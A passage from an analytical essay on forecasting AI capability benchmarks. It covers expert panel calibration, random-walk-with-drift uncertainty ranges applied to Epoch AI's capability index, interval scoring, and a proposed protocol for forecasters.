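The individuals' average squared error therefore cannot be smaller than the variance of their central forecasts. For the panel, disagreement is already slightly larger than individual uncertainty, so the experts' own ranges would be a little too narrow even if the group's average were exactly right on every question. Any error in that average would make the shortfall larger.

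If the pooled distribution were exactly right and all the distributions were normal, individual experts' 80% ranges would contain only about 53% of results. This estimate is rough because the shares of 49% and 51% are averages over very different questions and depend on assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution. But it shows how a group can have a realistic combined range while most of its members are overconfident.

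This makes the AI Digest's result less reassuring for long-range forecasts. Its respondents started from recent scores and forecast only a year ahead, while many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040. Individual ranges that are wide enough for next year's benchmark scores may be much too narrow for questions on which experts disagree this strongly.

Charts of expert forecasts can also be confusing. Murphy and colleagues plot the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, and warn that these are not confidence intervals. The bands show only how much the experts' medians differ. If all the experts gave the same median but were very unsure of it, the bands would shrink to a line.

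### Early results from the expert panel

Most of the panel's questions are still open, but some forecasts have already proved partly wrong, because a record can only rise. In the first surveys, from 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so the record on Tiers 1 to 3 has very likely passed 75% too, about four years before the date in the question.

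The panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of experts gave it more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. Victoria Bazir, in a summary of the results, puts the chance by 2030 at 20%. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof came in the earliest fifth of the experts' distribution, so it was a surprise, but they had not ruled it out.

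Forecasts for shorter periods were also too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for 2030.

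The jump was less dramatic than these percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Each of the four previous best models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck could explain part of the gain. The result still counts against the forecast, because the question was about the best recorded score, which includes any luck. Forecasts of the record on a small test need a higher upper limit to allow for this.

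By spring 2026, the experts had raised some of their expectations, but new results were still arriving quickly. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

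On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, this was nearly 90% of the gain the median expert had expected by December. It already exceeded the public's median forecast. One more doubling would bring the year's result to more than 6 hours, well above all three median forecasts.

These panel results are strong evidence that the central forecasts were often too low, but we can learn little about spread from medians alone. The AI Digest has opened another survey for 2026, which will provide a second year of individual ranges to compare with those from 2025.

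## How wide should a range be to allow for uneven progress?

Forecasters can set the width of a range by judgement or calculate it from how much progress has varied in the past. The second method has been used for longer outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They then checked whether the forecast errors were as large as the method predicted.

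### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

This model, a random walk with drift, gives a different forecast after a surprising year than a straight line fitted through time. Suppose an index normally gains 11 points a year but gains only 6 this year. The straight-line forecast for next year is back on the line, which means a gain of 16 points to make up the shortfall. The random-walk forecast adds the usual 11 points to the new, lower level, so the shortfall remains. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

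A forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times that average, and its error has two parts:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + (sum of the next τ shocks).

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of τ shocks has a variance of τK². The estimated average has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together, these give

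variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from good and bad years accumulating, and the second from not knowing the average rate. The formula has the same form as the earlier combination of ensembles A and B, but one record of yearly changes now determines both parts. With K = 4 points and four past changes, the standard deviations are:

| Years ahead | From accumulated swings | From the average rate | Total |
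|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 23.7 |

The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as many years ahead as the data go back. A longer record reduces only the second part. With 40 past changes instead of four, the total would fall from 23.7 to 14.1 points for ten years ahead, but only from 4.5 to 4.05 for one year ahead.

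K is also an estimate, and a short record can make it much too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For four past changes, an 80% range extends 1.64 standard deviations each way instead of 1.28, and a 95% range extends 3.18 instead of 1.96.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They forecast each technology's cost from every possible starting year to every later year in the data, using only the five yearly changes before the starting year. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the K estimated from the same five changes so that they could combine errors from steady and erratic technologies.

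The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as τ + τ²/m, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. The main reason seems to be that yearly changes were not independent, because a good year often came after another good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock carry over:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1),

where v is a new shock each year and θ is the share that affects the following year too. A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors at almost every horizon, and the scaled errors then followed the Student distribution closely. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next.

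For long records and long horizons, this correction multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63, the factor is 1.9, which makes the ranges about 38% wider.

Part of that extra width probably makes up for other faults in the model. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the yearly changes, the average was about 0.25, which they rejected after testing because it predicted errors that were too small. The data also contain several trend breaks that add to the errors but are not included in the model. A range calibrated on those errors therefore makes some allowance for breaks, provided future breaks are about as large and common as past ones.

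Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested in detail. If average rates of progress had changed quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. However, their choice of technologies probably makes the trends look more reliable than they were, because they used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last.

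### Experience curves

Lafond and colleagues replaced time with experience. An experience curve assumes that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage every time its cumulative production doubles. Their model says that the yearly change in log cost is the yearly growth in log cumulative production, X, multiplied by a constant ω, plus a shock. The error variance becomes

σ² × (τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)),

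where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If production always grows at the same rate, the expression in brackets is τ + τ²/m again.

When tested on past data, experience curves were only slightly more accurate than a plain time trend, even though Lafond and colleagues used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Cumulative production grew so smoothly that knowing it added almost nothing to knowing the date. For solar panels, the two methods gave nearly identical central forecasts, and the experience curve's range was only slightly narrower.

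AI forecasters who tie progress to computing power face a similar choice. If compute growth halved, this kind of model would predict slower progress and less uncertainty about the average rate, because the second term would fall to a quarter of its size. But that holds only if the path of compute is known. A forecast for a calendar date also has to include uncertainty about future compute, which could widen the range again.

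Experience curves are more useful for policy questions, such as how far progress would slow if governments restricted chip sales. But Lafond and colleagues stress that this use requires production to cause the fall in costs, which the correlation alone doesn't establish. The same caution applies to compute and AI capability.

### Ranges for the capability index

Farmer and Lafond did not study AI, so the following ranges are new calculations that apply their formula to the ECI. On Epoch AI's older scores, the record stood at 154.0 at the end of 2025, and the four yearly gains had a mean of 11.2 points and a standard deviation of 4.0. The 80% range for the end of 2026 is

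154.0 + 11.2 ± 1.64 × 4.0 × √(1 + 1/4),

or about 158 to 172. For the end of 2028, three times the average gain gives a centre of 187.7, and the last factor becomes √(3 + 9/4), so the range is about 173 to 203.

The correction for correlated changes barely affects the 2026 range, but with θ at 0.63 it widens the 2028 range to about 170 to 206. The correction is only approximate for such a short record, and it may not suit the ECI at all. Costs are often averaged over a year, which makes successive changes look correlated. The ECI series uses year-end records, where measurement errors and the timing of releases lower this correlation by raising one year's gain at the expense of the next.

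### The result for 2026 so far

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is above the calculated range of 158 to 172, but the comparison mixes two versions of the index. On Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the record at the end of 2025 was 155.1. These scores give yearly gains only for 2024 and 2025, so the gains for 2022 and 2023 still come from the older version. The four gains average 11.4 points, again with a standard deviation of 4.0, and the 80% range becomes about 159 to 174.

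The new score is almost exactly at the upper end of the range, close to the 90th percentile of the forecast. Because it is rounded, it could be just inside or just outside the range. Any higher score before the end of the year would put the final result outside. A 90% range would have run from 156 to 177.

The record in the September data was only 162.5, so more of the year's gain came in the ten weeks after 1 September than in the eight months before. A check of the forecast at the end of August would have shown a fairly ordinary year.

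Epoch AI published its own 90% prediction intervals with the September data. The interval for the end of 2026 is 166.2 to 176.3. Epoch AI calculated it by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records, repeating the fit on 500 resampled versions of the index, and adding the scatter of models around each line. In this method, the scatter does not accumulate from year to year as it would in a random walk. The method also does not account for the chance that a different set of 13 models would have given a different slope, which makes the interval too narrow for forecasts several years ahead.

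For the last four months of 2026, a random walk from the September record would have given a 90% range of about 161 to 172, roughly as wide as Epoch AI's interval, but would have missed the November score. Epoch AI's interval, which had an upper limit of about 174 for the week of the announcement, did better because it was centred on a faster trend of 14 points a year. Over such a short period, the assumed growth rate mattered more than how the spread was calculated.

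### How far to trust these ranges

The biggest weakness is the estimate of K. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 15 points, so the correct 80% range for one year's gain could extend anywhere from 3 to more than 20 points on each side of the centre. The Student distribution allows for this uncertainty on average, but the true value of K is still unknown.

The value of K for the ECI can be roughly checked against other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger swings. Across their 53 technologies, K was about three quarters of the average yearly improvement, plus a small constant. For the ECI, K is only about a third of the average yearly improvement. If AI followed the usual relationship, K would be about 8.5 points, and the 80% range for the end of 2026 would run from no gain to a score of about 179. This relationship may not hold for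 the ECI, however, because the ECI improves much faster than any technology in the study if 5 points are equivalent to one doubling. The ratio of K to average improvement also varied among the fast-improving technologies, from about half for transistors to almost one for DNA sequencing.

Errors in the index could also have made K too large. The newer version of the index may help because it allows direct comparisons between models, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The uncertainty that matters to a forecaster is in the difference between two record holders' scores, not in each score.

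Epoch AI refits the index when it adds results, so the November score of 174 may not be on exactly the same scale as the September score of 155.1. A shift of a fraction of a point could move the result into or out of the range.

A possible trend break affects the centre of the range as well as its width. If the rate rose to about 14 points a year in 2024, the forecast for the end of 2026 should have been centred near 170, and a score of 174 would be unremarkable. If the rate is still about 11, 2026 has already been an exceptionally fast year. The formula gives 2022 and 2023 the same weight as 2024 and 2025 when forecasting next year, which is a mistake if the rate has changed.

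### Models in which the rate changes

One way to allow for a changing rate is to let the drift μ follow its own random walk. Each year's rate is then last year's rate plus a small random change with standard deviation q. A change in the rate affects every later year, so its contribution to the error variance grows roughly with the cube of the horizon:

extra variance = q² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6.

With K at 4 points and q at 2, the standard deviation of the total gain is 4.5 points after one year, 10.2 after three and 41 after ten. Without the drifting rate, it would be 4, 6.9 and 12.6. All of these figures leave out uncertainty about the initial rate. The model suits gradual changes of unknown timing, but four gains are too few to estimate q and K separately. The forecaster must therefore choose q largely by judgement, and that choice largely determines the width of the long-range forecast.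 In Farmer and Lafond's data, errors in forecasts up to 20 years ahead did not grow this quickly, which is evidence against large drifts in the rates of progress of most ordinary technologies.

A jump model instead assumes that most years are similar and a few bring a breakthrough. Suppose ordinary gains average 9 points with a standard deviation of 2.5, and each year has a 25% chance of an extra 8 points. The overall mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 4.3. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 5% chance of a gain above 18 points, while the jump model gives 9% and also makes very slow years rarer. The jump model is therefore more useful to a planner who worries mainly about sudden progress, even though both models have the same standard deviation.

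The frequency of jumps is hard to estimate. If one of the past four years had a jump, the 95% interval for the yearly chance of a jump runs from under 1% to about 81%. The forecaster also has to decide whether a jump raises only the level of capability or also its growth rate. Reasoning models seem to have raised both, and after a jump like that, a forecast that assumes jumps raise only the level would be too low every year.

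### Mixing several curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can use a weighted mixture of several, in which a curve with a 30% weight supplies 30% of the simulated paths. Like a forecast pooled from several people, the mixture reflects the differences between its curves. This would have helped with METR's data, where four curves fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching long time horizons.

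New results can change the weights. If someone at the start of 2026 gave equal chances to average rates of 11 and 14 points a year, both with yearly swings of 4 points, a gain of 18.9 points, the difference between the November and September scores, would be about three times as likely at the faster rate. The chance of the faster rate would then rise from 50% to about 77%.

The mixture only includes futures that its author thought of. Draper's ten oil-price models all missed the actual price, and no weighting of them would have produced a good forecast unless some of their ranges had been much wider. Each curve also needs its own random good and bad years, because a mixture of smooth curves has a wide range but no year-to-year variability, like ensemble A.

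### Using past forecast errors

Forecasters can also widen their ranges to match their past errors. If a forecaster's typical error has been 1.5 times the stated standard deviation, the simplest correction is to multiply future standard deviations by 1.5. The errors should come from real forecasts or hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which ranges based on a model's errors on its own training data were too narrow.

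Multiplying the spread widens a range but doesn't correct bias, the tendency of forecasts to miss in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster had predicted each year's ECI gain from the average of all earlier gains since 2022. The forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have been too low by 8.1, 1.3 and 7.5 points, counting only the progress in 2026 up to 11 November. The root mean square of these errors is 6.4 points, but their standard deviation around their average of 5.6 points is only 3.8. The forecaster could widen the range, raise its centre or do some of each. Three errors are too few to settle how much of the problem was bias.

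Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range without assuming a normal or Student distribution. In its basic form, the forecaster ranks the absolute errors from n past forecasts from smallest to largest. For 80% coverage, the error with rank 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, sets the distance from the new central forecast to each end of the range. If the errors are exchangeable, it is mathematically guaranteed that, on average, at least 80% of such ranges will contain the outcome. Exchangeable means that the order of the errors carries no information, so the new error is as likely as any of the old ones to be the largest.

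Yearly AI data barely meet the minimum for this method. An 80% range requires at least four past errors, a 90% range nine and a 95% range 19. A forecast for 2023 based only on the gain in 2022 would have been 2.4 points too high. Including that error gives four ECI errors by the end of 2026. The rule would then select the largest error, so the 80% range for 2027 would extend 8.1 points each side of the central forecast.

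That is close to the random walk's 7.3 points for 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But a trend break would violate the main condition, because errors tend to be larger after a break than before it. Some versions of conformal prediction widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each hit. They keep coverage near the target over many forecasts even when conditions change, but with one outcome a year, collecting enough forecasts could take decades.

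### Are wide ranges too vague to use?

A planner could object that a forecast of 159 to 174 is too wide to be informative. A narrower range looks more useful, and some will turn out right. A fair comparison gives wide and narrow forecasts the same central estimate and scores them on the same outcomes.

The table does this for the ECI, centring each forecast on the average of all earlier gains since 2022. The narrow forecast is an 80% confidence interval for the average gain, and the wide one is the 80% prediction interval from Farmer and Lafond's formula without the correction for correlated changes. The scores are Winkler interval scores, where lower is better.

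| Year | Actual gain | Narrow range | Score | Wide range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 4.7 to 12.1 | 51 | 1.9 to 14.8 | 29 |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 5.8 to 16.3 | 11 | 0.6 to 21.6 | 21 |
| 2026, to 11 November | 18.9 | 8.1 to 14.7 | 49 | 4.1 to 18.7 | 17 |
| Average | | | 37 | | 22 |

The narrow forecast scored better in 2025, an ordinary year, and much worse in the two fast years. A range can also be too wide. A range of 0 to 40 points every year would never have missed, but it would have scored 40, worse than either of the other forecasts.

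These forecasts are calculated from scores that Epoch AI estimated later, so nobody could have issued exactly these forecasts at the time. Three outcomes are also too few to establish the best width. The outcome was above the wide range in 2024 and, by a fifth of a point, in 2026, which suggests that a higher centre would have improved both forecasts.

The wide range is still specific enough to plan with. At the start of 2026, a team using it to decide how difficult to make its tests could have prepared for a gain of about 11 points and kept harder tests ready for a gain of 19. With the narrow range, the same team would have considered any gain above 15 points unlikely.

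### A protocol for forecasters

Forecasters can avoid many of the problems in the existing record by fixing the rules before the outcome is known.

1. **Freeze the data.** Save the scores, the release dates, the list of benchmarks or tasks and the version of the software that combines them. Specify whether unreleased models count and on which date the year ends.
2. **Plan for revisions.** If the index changes, take the values for the start and end of each year from the same version. Where possible, also test new models on the frozen set of benchmarks, so that a change in the index doesn't look like a change in progress.
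3. **Run hindcasts.** Apply the method to earlier years, using only the data available then, and publish the misses on each side. Repeat the exercise on simulated data, as Farmer and Lafond did, to see how large the errors could be by chance.
4. **Publish whole paths.** Release several thousand simulated paths, along with the assumed average rate, the size of yearly swings, the treatment of trend breaks and the weight on each curve. The paths should rise in steps, as a real record does. Provide one version with measurement error and one without.
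5. **Publish a simple rival.** Issue a random walk with drift at the same time, from the same data. A more elaborate model should beat it on later outcomes before anyone relies on the extra detail.
6. **Score gains and levels separately.** At the end of each year, find where both the new level and the year's gain fall in their forecast distributions. After several years, compare the standard deviation of the observed gains with that of the gains within each simulated path.

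Scoring a forecast only on the level of the ECI can hide misses on the annual gain two years in a row. Suppose the ECI gains 19 points in 2026 and 4 in 2027. It would end 2027 at about 178, almost exactly where the random walk from the end of 2025 is centred. But both gains would fall outside the 80% range for a single year, 4.1 to 18.7 points, the first above it and the second below.
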